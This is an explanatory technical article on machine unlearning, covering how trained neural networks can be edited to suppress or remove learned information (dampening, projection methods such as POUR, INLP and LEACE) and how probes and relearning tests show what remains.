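# Removing learned information from neural networks by editing their internals, and the limits for language models

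## What does it mean to remove information from a trained network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained weights hold what the network has learned, but not as separate records. An administrator can remove a phone number from a database by deleting its row, but in a network the phone number affects weights that also serve other purposes. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody has a clean way to find and remove a single training example. Removing information therefore means changing the function so that one learned thing is gone and everything else stays the same. Researchers call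 this aim machine unlearning. One approach is to edit the network without retraining it, by computing a change to its internals and applying it directly.

The demand for removing information comes from law and from safety. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for their personal data to be erased, and machine-learning researchers often take it to cover models trained on that data, though this is still disputed. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of copyrighted articles. Developers also want models not to have knowledge that would help someone build a bioweapon or attack a computer system, because users can get past a model's trained refusals through prompting.

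### From a prompt to an answer

Editing methods for language models act on particular points inside a transformer, the architecture that nearly all of these models use. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example prompt "Beats Music is owned by", for which the correct next word is "Apple".

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 and GPT-J, the two older open models in that study). It then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. That vector is the token's first hidden state. A stack of layers, 48 in the larger GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J, updates the hidden states one after another. Leaving out some normalisation steps, each layer does this for every token:

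new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores that token and all earlier ones, then adds a blend of their contents weighted by the scores. This is how the final token "by" can receive information about "Beats Music". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers interpret the two matrices as a memory, in which the first detects a pattern and the second supplies the associated content, and much of the work on editing relies on this interpretation.

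After the last layer, the model multiplies an output matrix by the hidden state of "by" to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. If "Apple" has the highest probability, the model usually outputs it, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process for the next token.

A network's weights stay the same for every prompt, while its hidden states are computed anew for each one and then discarded. A fact that doesn't appear in the output can still be present in a hidden state. Even if it is absent from the hidden states that one prompt produces, it can still be recoverable from the weights.

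Geva and colleagues blocked parts of the computation to see how the model gets to "Apple", and found three steps. Early MLP layers add many attributes of the company to the hidden state of the subject's last token, "Music". Information about the relation, "is owned by", passes to the final token. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state, a pattern they observed in about 70% of predictions. When they stopped the final token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by as much as 60%. Other transformers may work differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to factual recall than the MLP layers do.

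### Data, associations and concepts

The most precise request is to remove the influence of particular training data, such as a text containing the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". The texts to be forgotten are called the forget set, and the rest are the retain set. The influence of the forget set can extend well beyond its exact wording. In *Position*, a paper on the use of the word "unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematical problems. Blocking those particular answers would leave any general skill the model had learned from them, and that skill should also be removed unless the model would have learned it from the retain set anyway.

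An association is a learned link from an input to an output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write it as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). Such a link usually doesn't correspond to a specific list of documents. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of "Biden is the US president", which appears across news articles, books and casual messages. The boundaries of an association are also hard to determine. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that is supposed to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. Whoever requests the removal has to decide, because no algorithm settles the question.

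The boundary is even harder to draw for a whole concept, such as Harry Potter, grammatical gender or the synthesis of toxins. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer who deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still have photographs of people in Spiderman costumes in the data, but deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far more than Spiderman. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers tend to collect or generate sample texts about the concept and use them as the forget set. A method can do well on these samples while leaving much of the concept in the network.

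### Retraining, fine-tuning and editing

Retraining from scratch is the simplest remedy to understand. The developer deletes the forget set and trains a new network on the remaining data. The deleted data cannot have influenced the new weights, so the developer needs no further proof that its influence is gone. For a large language model, this is usually too expensive. A cheaper variant, SISA, splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each, so a deletion request requires retraining only the model whose part held the data. SISA must be set up before training starts, so it cannot be used on models already trained without it.

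Fine-tuning to forget starts from the finished model and continues training with a different objective. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set instead. On its own this easily ruins the model, so most methods add a second term that rewards good performance on the retain set:

total loss = forgetting loss + λ × retaining loss

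The number λ sets the balance between the two. The weights then change in many small steps, and nobody specifies in advance where.

Editing without retraining applies a computed change directly to the network. An editor may add a calculated matrix to the weights of one MLP layer, project a direction out of the hidden states, or switch off selected neurons. Ordinary pruning also deletes parameters, but it does so to make the network smaller, so *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) distinguishes it from unlearning.

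Editing can use some of the same techniques as training. Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), uses a formula to change one weight matrix so that it maps the vector for "Space Needle" to a new vector that leads the model to answer "Paris". ROME first finds this new vector by gradient descent, the technique used to train networks. It adjusts a candidate vector until the model answers "Paris" when the candidate is inserted at the chosen point. The weights stay fixed during this search, and the formula then changes them in one step, so ROME still counts as editing.

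A trained mask is closer to the border between editing and fine-tuning. An optimiser learns which neurons or weights to switch off, typically from examples of what the network should forget and what it should retain. The method counts as editing because the remaining weights keep their old values. But a mask with a separate entry for every weight gives the optimiser a lot of freedom, and it should be grouped with fine-tuning when comparing how much compute and data methods need.

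### Suppression and removal

Suppression stops information from appearing in a model's outputs. Removal leaves nothing in the weights from which anyone could recover it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact meaning with a small thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a second world in which the year was 1949 and a model learned that instead. If a procedure really removes the answer, the weights it leaves behind should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In symbols:

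I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the trained weights, U is the removal procedure and Y is the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could realistically guess from everything else the model has learned.

A model that passes a test for suppression can still fail a test for removal. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Llama 2 that had learned a collection of news articles. One question asked in what year, according to Elton John, the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted John and David Furnish's stag party. The right answer is 2005. After treatment with negative preference optimisation, a fine-tuning method that makes forget-set answers less probable, the model answered 2004, which counts as forgetting by the usual standard.

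The researchers then attached a probe, a small trained decoder that tries to generate the answer directly from a hidden state, three layers before the end of the network, and it produced 2005. They had trained such probes on four fifths of the forget-set questions and tested them on the remaining fifth, so that a probe could not succeed just by memorising the answers. The correct year is less likely to be a lucky guess because the probe also produced 2005 for models treated with two other methods, and across the news questions the probes in the final layers recovered more information than the treated models' own outputs revealed.

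A transformer's hidden state can retain information that its output doesn't reveal. Suppose that moving a hidden state in a certain direction raises the score of every vocabulary token by the same amount. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the output probabilities stay the same. Information encoded along that direction therefore remains in the hidden state but can't be detected from the output. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that leakage at the output can be zero while the hidden state retains an arbitrarily large amount of information. The theorem shows only that this is possible, so experiments are needed to test whether a given method has this result.

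Probes are better at detecting information than at showing that it is absent. Deeb and Roger note that simple probes have poor accuracy on models treated with RMU, a method that scrambles hidden states on hazardous topics, yet jailbreak prompts can still extract the knowledge. Their own test retrains a treated model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then checks whether it recovers other, independent ones. Most of those facts came back.

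*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a middle level between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting, where knowledge is weaker in the hidden states but still present. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of small networks, also treats a small output, a recoverable readout and a weakened internal contribution as separate outcomes.

### Judging success

Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the intended new output, or no longer gives the old one, on the edited prompt. Meng and colleagues count how often the new object ("Paris") is more probable than the old one ("Seattle") after the edit. They measure generalisation by repeating the count on paraphrases of the prompt, because an edit that works for only one wording has changed very little.

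Specificity is how well an edit leaves other knowledge unchanged, and the score depends heavily on which other knowledge the test includes. On an older benchmark that checks randomly chosen unrelated facts, every method Meng and colleagues tried scored about the same as the unedited model. They then tested closely related subjects, such as other things in Seattle when the edit is about the Space Needle. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-J had an efficacy of 100%, but the edited model got nearly nine in ten of those prompts wrong.

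Robustness is resistance to attempts to recover the information through adversarial prompts, probes or relearning. A model that merely suppresses an answer can score well on efficacy, generalisation and specificity, so a claim of removal depends most on robustness.

These scores don't specify what the model should do instead. Liu asks who the model should think Biden is, if not a politician. Zero is not clearly the right score on the forget set either. Yoon and colleagues observe that a model that never saw the data would still guess some answers partly correctly. A model that refuses every question would score zero, but it would behave quite differently from one that never saw the data. The usual reference point is therefore a model retrained without the data, which shows how much ignorance to expect. Formally, if D is the training data and F the forget set, the unlearned model should follow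 the same probability distribution as models trained on D without F. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give different weights. Approximate versions allow a small, stated distance between the distributions.

For large language models, the reference model is usually unavailable. Retraining costs too much, outsiders cannot see the training data, and for a fact or a concept there may be no identifiable F to leave out. Some benchmarks avoid these problems by using invented material. TOFU, for example, uses fictitious authors who appear only in a short round of fine-tuning, so making a reference model takes little compute.

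A retrained model may still produce what its developer wanted to remove. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, which can still use what it learned from personal photographs in which he appears. The two standards can therefore give different results. If the remaining data imply a fact, a retrained model meets the reference exactly but still carries information about the answer. The standards give the same result for facts that nobody could infer from the remaining data, and Deeb and Roger restrict themselves to such facts.

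Researchers also disagree about how to classify editing. Yoon and colleagues would not call it unlearning, because it overwrites an answer and leaves the influence of the training data in place. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods by intention in their survey *SoK*. They count subtracting a computed weight difference as an attempt at removal, and editing interpretable features or pruning located parameters as suppression. For Xu and colleagues, an edit supports a claim of removal only as far as someone has tested for what remains of the old association, whatever the method's designers intended.

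## How well does removal work on classifiers?

Removal is easiest to test on image classifiers. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so the request is clear (forget "rocket", keep everything else) and every answer is either right or wrong. The networks are also small enough that researchers can retrain one without the forgotten class and use it as the reference model. Most of the experiments use ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and the datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each dataset contains 60,000 small photographs, sorted into 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100.

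An image classifier has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder is a stack of layers that turns the image into a hidden state z. The head has one vector w for each class and computes that class's score as the dot product w · z, usually plus a constant called the bias. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score.

Forget accuracy is the share of images of the forgotten class that the edited network still labels correctly. Retained accuracy is the same share for all the other classes. A model retrained without the class has a forget accuracy of 0%, because it never learned to give that label. A good edit should therefore reach 0% and leave retained accuracy roughly unchanged.

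### Reaching 0% without forgetting anything

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into three classes, cat, dog and truck, and its hidden state has two numbers. The head's vectors point in three evenly spaced directions: (0, 1) for cat, (0.87, −0.5) for dog and (−0.87, −0.5) for truck. A photograph of a cat produces the hidden state (0.3, 2). The scores are 2.00 for cat, −0.74 for dog and −1.26 for truck, so the network classifies the photograph as a cat.

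Subtracting 10 from the bias for "cat" changes the scores to −8.00, −0.74 and −1.26, so the network labels the photograph "dog". If "cat" never led by more than 10, forget accuracy is 0%. Retained accuracy can't fall, because any dog that the network labelled correctly still has "dog" as its highest score. It may rise, because some dogs that were mislabelled as cats may now be labelled correctly. But the edit leaves every hidden state unchanged, including the photograph's, which is still (0.3, 2). Adding 10 to the bias restores the whole class.

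Golatkar, Achille and Soatto described this problem in an early paper on the subject, *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019). They pointed out that a handwritten-digit classifier that no longer outputs "9" may still contain information about nines. To count as removal, a method has to erase that information, which the bias trick doesn't do.

### Adding noise and shrinking weights

Golatkar and colleagues require the edited weights to follow the same probability distribution as those of a network that never saw the forget set, so that no test of the weights can reveal anything about the forgotten data. Adding enough random noise to every weight would achieve this but make the network useless, so the noise has to go into weights that can change without much loss of accuracy on the retained classes.

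Their analysis gives a limit on how far apart the two distributions can be. Let h(w) be the weights after a computed correction, w′ the weights from training without the forget set, and Σ the covariance of the noise, which describes how strong it is in each direction. Then:

distance ≤ ½ × average of (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′)

An editor can make the right-hand side small by moving the weights closer to w′, or by adding strong noise in the directions where they still differ. If the loss were exactly quadratic, a single step computed from its slope and curvature on the retained data would reach w′. The loss of a real network isn't exactly quadratic, so noise has to mask the remaining difference.

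To decide how much noise each weight can take, the method uses Fisher information, calculated on the retained data. For a single weight θᵢ this is

Fᵢ = average of (slope of log p(label | image) with respect to θᵢ)²

A high value means that a small change in the weight strongly affects the network's predictions on those images. Adding heavy noise to weights with low values has little effect on performance on the retained classes. The method is called Fisher forgetting.

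One removal method did badly when Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) tested it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*. Accuracy on rockets, the class being removed, fell to 0%, but accuracy on the other 99 classes fell to 1.18%, about the same as random guessing. The procedure took eight hours, while retraining took half an hour. The three researchers developed a competing method, but they report that another group had seen the same loss of accuracy on the retained classes.

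Their own method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, uses the same measure of importance but changes far fewer weights. It calculates Fᵢ twice, once on the forget set and once on all the training data, and selects a weight only if

F(forget)ᵢ > α × F(all)ᵢ

It then multiplies each selected weight by

β = min(λ × F(all)ᵢ / F(forget)ᵢ, 1)

The editor chooses the values of α and λ. For ResNet-18 on the CIFAR data, Foster and colleagues used α = 10 and λ = 1. With these settings, a weight that is 8 times as important for rockets as for the training data in general stays the same, while one that is 20 times as important shrinks to a twentieth of its value. Every selected weight loses more than nine tenths of its value, so dampening is close to deletion. Forgetting rockets changed only 1.7% of the weights and took two minutes. Afterwards, the model's accuracy was 0% on rockets and 74.5% on the retained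 data, compared with 72.8% on the retained data for the retrained model.

A developer needs to calculate the importance values for the full training data only once, and can then store them, discard the data, and still handle later requests.

### Removing directions

A class may not have its own weights, but it may have its own directions in the hidden states. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, look for such directions in every layer, using a small sample of images and no gradients. The method has four steps:

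1. Run some images of the forgotten class and some of the retained classes through the network, and record the inputs to each layer.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to each of the two sets of recordings. This gives a list of perpendicular directions and shows how much of the variation lies along each one.
3. Give every direction an importance between 0 and 1 according to its share of the variation. Combine the directions and their importances into one matrix for the forgotten class, P_f, and one for the retained classes, P_r.
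4. Replace the layer's weights θ with (I − P_f(I − P_r))θ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

If a direction appears in both lists, with importance f for the forgotten class and r for the retained classes, the layer keeps a fraction 1 − f(1 − r) of it. For example, suppose cats are the forgotten class and dogs are retained. If they share a direction for fur, with f = 0.9 and r = 0.95, the layer keeps about 96% of it. If another direction matters almost only for cats, with f = 0.9 and r = 0.05, the layer keeps about 15%.

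On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the edited networks averaged 94.2% accuracy on the retained classes and 0.03% on the forgotten class over ten experiments, each removing a different class. The retrained models scored 94.8% and 0%. The method also scales to ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. It lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on the forgotten class from 80.6% to 0.2%, and its accuracy on the retained classes fell by about 1.5 points. Kodge and colleagues didn't retrain a model for comparison at that scale because it was too expensive.

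With "cat" removed, a network called VGG11 labelled most cats as other animals, especially dogs, and the retrained network did much the same. An edit that only assigned wrong labels at random would not produce this pattern, but the bias trick would, because it gives each cat image the label with the next-highest score.

POUR-P, from Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, removes just one direction, at the very end of the encoder. If w is the head's vector for the forgotten class, the method computes

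P = I − wwᵀ / ‖w‖²

and replaces the hidden state z with Pz. This subtracts whatever part of z points along w. The justification comes from neural collapse, a pattern that appears in classifiers after long training. The hidden states of each class gather around a single point, and these points spread out at equal angles, as do the head's vectors. Le and colleagues prove that if one class is projected out of this arrangement, the others are again at equal angles, which is the best possible arrangement for telling them apart.

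The three-class example has this geometry. Projecting out the cat direction turns (0.3, 2) into (0.3, 0). The scores are now 0 for cat, 0.26 for dog and −0.26 for truck, so the network outputs "dog", as it did after the bias trick. The difference between the dog and truck scores is still 0.52, and the projection leaves that difference unchanged for any other image too. The three vectors add up to zero, so once the cat score is 0, the other two scores must also add up to 0. Unless both are 0, one of them is positive and therefore higher than the cat score. In the ideal geometry, POUR-P and a sufficiently lowered bias therefore give the same labels.

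POUR-P scored almost perfectly on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Its forget accuracy was 0%, and its retained accuracy was 77.65%, compared with 77.69% before the edit and 76.28% for the retrained model. But POUR-P leaves the encoder unchanged, so Le and colleagues omit it from their comparison of hidden states. On CIFAR-10, they tested whether an attacker could use the encoder's hidden states to work out which images of the forgotten class had been in the training data. The attack succeeded 56.7% of the time both before and after the edit.

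A second version, POUR-D, fine-tunes the encoder to produce the projected states itself. This does change the hidden states, but retained accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls to 73.4%.

Projection removes a class less completely when the class vectors come from text. CLIP, a network that matches images with written descriptions, can classify an image by comparing it with the encoded name of each class. Le and colleagues projected individual names out of its image representations. Accuracy fell from 94% to 14% for goldfish, from 94% to 22% for fire salamanders and from 100% to 6% for bison, while accuracy on the other classes changed by less than three percentage points. Some accuracy may remain on the forgotten class because encoded names don't have to add up to zero. All the other scores can then be negative, so the forgotten class's score of 0 can be the highest.

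### Averages can hide a failure

The table shows accuracy in per cent beside that of retrained models, all of which score 0% on the forgotten class.

| Edit | Network and data | Retained classes, retrained model | Retained classes, edited model | Forgotten class, edited model | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher forgetting | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, rocket | 72.8 | 1.2 | 0 | Foster and colleagues |
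| Dampening | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, rocket | 72.8 | 74.5 | 0 | Foster and colleagues |
| Dampening | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100, rocket | 90.1 | 88.9 | 0 | Foster and colleagues |
| Dampening | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, mean of 10 classes | 94.8 | 85.8 | 4.4 | Kodge and colleagues |
| Dampening | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, mean of 10 classes | 76.8 | 76.5 | 1.6 | Kodge and colleagues |
| Singular values | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, mean of 10 classes | 94.8 | 94.2 | 0.03 | Kodge and colleagues |
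| Singular values | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, mean of 10 classes | 76.8 | 73.6 | 0.3 | Kodge and colleagues |
| POUR-P | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 0 | Le and colleagues |
| POUR-P | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.3 | 77.7 | 0 | Le and colleagues |

Dampening looks less reliable in the tests by Kodge and colleagues than in those of its developers. Its low average accuracy on forgotten classes hides individual failures. On CIFAR-100, the average was 1.6% across the ten classes tested, with a standard deviation of 5.06 points, which is only possible if nine classes fell to 0% and one stayed at 16%. On CIFAR-10, the average of 4.4% and standard deviation of 12.8 points imply that one class kept an accuracy of about 40%. Retained accuracy varied even more, with a standard deviation of almost 26 points, so at least one edit badly damaged the rest of the network.

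The choice of settings probably explains part of the difference. Foster and colleagues searched for good values of α and λ on two classes, including rocket, the class in the table. The amount of data matters too. Kodge and colleagues tested dampening on ImageNet with a vision transformer. With 9,990 images of the retained classes, accuracy on the forgotten class was 0.2%. With 999 images, it was 20.2%, and accuracy on the retained classes fell from 79.9% to 55.0%.

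### Can the encoder still recognise the class?

To test whether a network still holds information about a forgotten class, researchers can freeze its encoder and train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the hidden states. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) applies this test to ten unlearning methods. DELETE, a fine-tuning method, was one of the best by ordinary standards on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Its accuracy on the forgotten class was 0% whichever of the ten classes was removed, and its accuracy on the remaining classes was 95.0%. Linear probes on the same networks still recognised the forgotten classes with 91.6% to 97.8% accuracy, about as well as the original network.

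Probes on retrained networks, whose encoders had never seen the class, serve as a control for that result, and they still reached 69.4% to 86.4%. An encoder that has learned to tell dogs, horses and deer apart produces hidden states that also separate cats fairly well, and the probe learns the rest from the labelled cats in its own training data. Only accuracy above the control is evidence that something remains from the original training. On CIFAR-10, probes on networks unlearned with DELETE clearly exceeded the control. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a larger collection, probes did about as well on retrained networks as on unlearned ones, so they give little evidence that anything remained.

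Dehghani and colleagues therefore developed a test that tries to restore the forgotten class without training on real images. It generates random vectors in the space of hidden states and has the network's head label them. The test keeps the labels in which the head is most confident. It relabels the least confident vectors as the forgotten class, because they probably lie near a boundary between classes, where traces of that class might be. It then trains only the head on these vectors and measures accuracy on real photographs.

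On CIFAR-10, DELETE's average forget accuracy rose from 0% to 95.2%, while its retained accuracy fell by about four points. Forget accuracy rose to only 32.7% for the retrained networks, which served as the control. SCRUB, another training-based method, reached 33.2%, even though linear probes on its encoders had scored 85% or more for every class.

The two tests also disagree in the other direction. On CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher, a method that trains the network to imitate an untrained one on the forget set, had lower probe scores than the retrained networks for at least seven of the ten classes. Yet its average forget accuracy after relearning was 97.1%, compared with 46.7% for the control. A network can do well on one test and badly on the other because a probe measures how well a new classifier can separate the class using labelled examples, while the relearning test measures how easily the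 existing head can recover the class without any.

A classifier may still retain information about a class after an attack fails to recover it. When DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 classes at once, an attack using synthetic vectors recovered none of them, but an older attack using five real images of each class brought average accuracy on those classes back to 39%.

This study doesn't directly test any of the edits described above, because all ten of its methods train the network. POUR-P doesn't need an experiment because it leaves the encoder's hidden states unchanged, so a probe on the frozen encoder would give the same result as before the edit. Dampening and the singular-value method change layers inside the encoder, so they could do better, but their low forget accuracy doesn't show whether they do.

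### Why a fixed label set makes success easy to overstate

A classifier outputs a separate score for each class, and forget accuracy depends only on whether the forgotten class's score is ever the highest. An edit can therefore reduce forget accuracy to 0% by changing a single number. Comparison with a retrained model is a better measure, but it doesn't reveal this, because the retrained model was never trained to use the label and also scores 0%.

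Removal methods can also be tuned on the same kind of measure used to judge them. Kodge and colleagues try many settings for each class and keep the network with the highest value of accuracy on the retained classes × (1 − accuracy on the forgotten class). They calculate this score on training images and report results on test images, so the reported numbers are genuine, but the search favors low accuracy on the forgotten class however the edit achieves it. They acknowledge that a large negative bias could produce good scores while information about the class remains in the weights.

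The comparison is more demanding when the removed pictures share a label with pictures that remain. Foster and colleagues also used a version of CIFAR-100 that groups the 100 classes into 20 broader ones, and tried to remove the sea pictures from one group. A ResNet-18 retrained without them still gave sea pictures the right broad label 91.5% of the time, because it had learned the label from the other pictures in the group. Dampening left 75.4%, closer to the retrained network than the 46.8% left by a fine-tuning method that trains on random wrong labels. Foster and colleagues warn that a network with too low a score can draw attention to what it was supposed to forget. If a classifier recognises other aircraft but labels a Boeing as a mushroom, an attacker has good reason to suspect that someone removed the Boeings.

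A language model also selects its output from a fixed list, its vocabulary, but each entry is used to express many facts. Lowering the score of "Paris" would affect every sentence about the city. Removing a single association requires changing how the model computes its answer.

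## How can a concept be projected out of hidden states?

Some of what a language model learns is easier to label than the association from "Eiffel Tower, is in" to "Paris". Every word in a sentence has a part of speech, and most biographies reveal whether their subject is a man or a woman. Such properties often correspond to directions in the hidden states, so an editor can try to project them out, as POUR-P does with image classes. Much of this work comes from research on fairness. For example, a classifier that screens job applications should not be able to use the applicant's gender, even if the hidden states it receives contain it.

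### Train, project, repeat

A linear classifier for a concept with two values scores each hidden state x by its dot product with a vector w. Projecting out w makes that score 0 for every input, so the classifier always gives the same answer. A new classifier may still succeed by using another direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step, in a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

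1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the hidden states.
2. Project out the direction it uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected states, and project out its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The result is one matrix that removes all these directions at once. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on GloVe, an older collection of word vectors with one fixed vector per word. Before removal, a linear classifier could separate thousands of strongly male-associated and female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing. Directions learned from data worked better than hand-picked ones. Ten rounds of INLP lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to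 80.7%.

INLP can need to remove hundreds of directions, and each one also carries other information. For biographies encoded by BERT, an older language model whose hidden states have 768 numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers.

### Why equal averages are enough

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues replaced the 35 projections with one in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). They projected out the difference between the average male-associated and female-associated vectors, and linear classifiers then did about as badly as after INLP.

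Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain why this works in *LEACE*. They call a concept linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict it with a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy usually used to train classifiers. They prove that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when all its classes have the same average hidden state.

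One direction of the proof is short. Let a linear classifier compute the scores b + Cx, where C is its weight matrix. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as high as the loss at the class's average score. Because the scores are linear in x, that average score is the score of the class's average hidden state. If every class has the same average μ, then

average of loss(b + Cx, label) ≥ average of loss(b + Cμ, label)

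The right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that outputs b + Cμ for every input, which is a constant guess.

Equal averages are equivalent to zero covariance between the label and every number in the hidden state. If Σ_xz is the covariance of the hidden state with the label, a matrix P therefore guards the concept if PΣ_xz = 0. Many matrices satisfy this. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses the one that moves the hidden states least, measured by average squared distance:

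r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and none are correlated. Q keeps only the part of the whitened vector that correlates with the label, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. Fitting the formula requires labelled examples but no gradient descent, because it uses only averages and covariances.

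### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers with mean (0, 0) and covariance matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Half the examples are labeled +1 and half −1, and the hidden state's covariance with the label is s = (1, 0). The average hidden state is then (1, 0) for examples labeled +1 and (−1, 0) for those labeled −1.

The obvious edit is an orthogonal projection that sets the first number to zero, so (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). For a label with two values and centred data, LEACE reduces to

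r(x) = x − s × (sᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

where Σ is the covariance matrix. Here Σ⁻¹s = (2/3, −1/3). For x = (3, 2) the numerator is 4/3 and the denominator is 2/3, so LEACE subtracts 2 × (1, 0) and the result is (1, 2).

In general, LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂/2, x₂). The new first number is the best linear estimate of the old one from x₂ alone. Since x₂ has no covariance with the label, x₂/2 has none either. Any weighted sum of x₂/2 and x₂ is a multiple of x₂, which a linear classifier could also compute from (0, x₂). The two edits therefore erase the label equally well for linear classifiers. But LEACE moves this hidden state by 2 instead of 3, and the average squared change over the whole dataset is 1.5 instead of 2.

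INLP does worse on the same data. The best least-squares classifier uses the direction (2, −1), because subtracting some of x₂ cancels variation in x₁ that is unrelated to the label. Projecting out that direction leaves the class averages at (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4), so they still differ. A second round removes the only remaining direction, and every hidden state becomes (0, 0).

Whether the smaller change is useful depends on what uses the hidden state next. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that all projections removing the same directions lead to the same predictions if a linear classifier is retrained on the edited states without regularisation. The choice of projection matters when the rest of the network stays frozen, as it usually does in a language model. The paper's own projection, SPLICE, also keeps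 the covariance with a second label unchanged, so that removing gender, for example, does less damage to information about profession.

### Gender in biographies

INLP and LEACE were both given the same practical test, using almost 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. BERT turns each biography into a hidden state, and a linear classifier predicts the profession from it. To measure bias, the researchers compare how often the classifier correctly labels men and women in the same profession, then combine the differences across professions into one number.

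After LEACE removed a single direction, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. In the earlier INLP experiment, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2% and the gap from 0.184 to 0.095.

When Belrose and colleagues then retrained the profession classifier on the edited states, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158. One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the averages for men and women over the whole dataset, while the gap compares men and women within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that a classifier might still predict gender among nurses alone, so they trained each INLP classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also treats protection within each task class as a separate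 requirement.

### Part of speech at every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer of a transformer changes the inputs to all later layers, so edits fitted separately on the original model may not work together. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit LEACE one layer at a time, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They edit the first layer's hidden states, run the edited states through that layer, fit the next edit on the output, and repeat for each remaining layer. INLP removes too many dimensions to be used this way. Belrose and colleagues report that applying it at several layers turns a model's output into gibberish.

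They removed part of speech, which a tagging program had labeled for about four million tokens. They measured next-token loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. As controls, they removed the same number of random directions and also tried SAL, which has the same linear guarantee but uses an orthogonal projection. The last column gives the loss of a model that predicts tokens only from how common they are.

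| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
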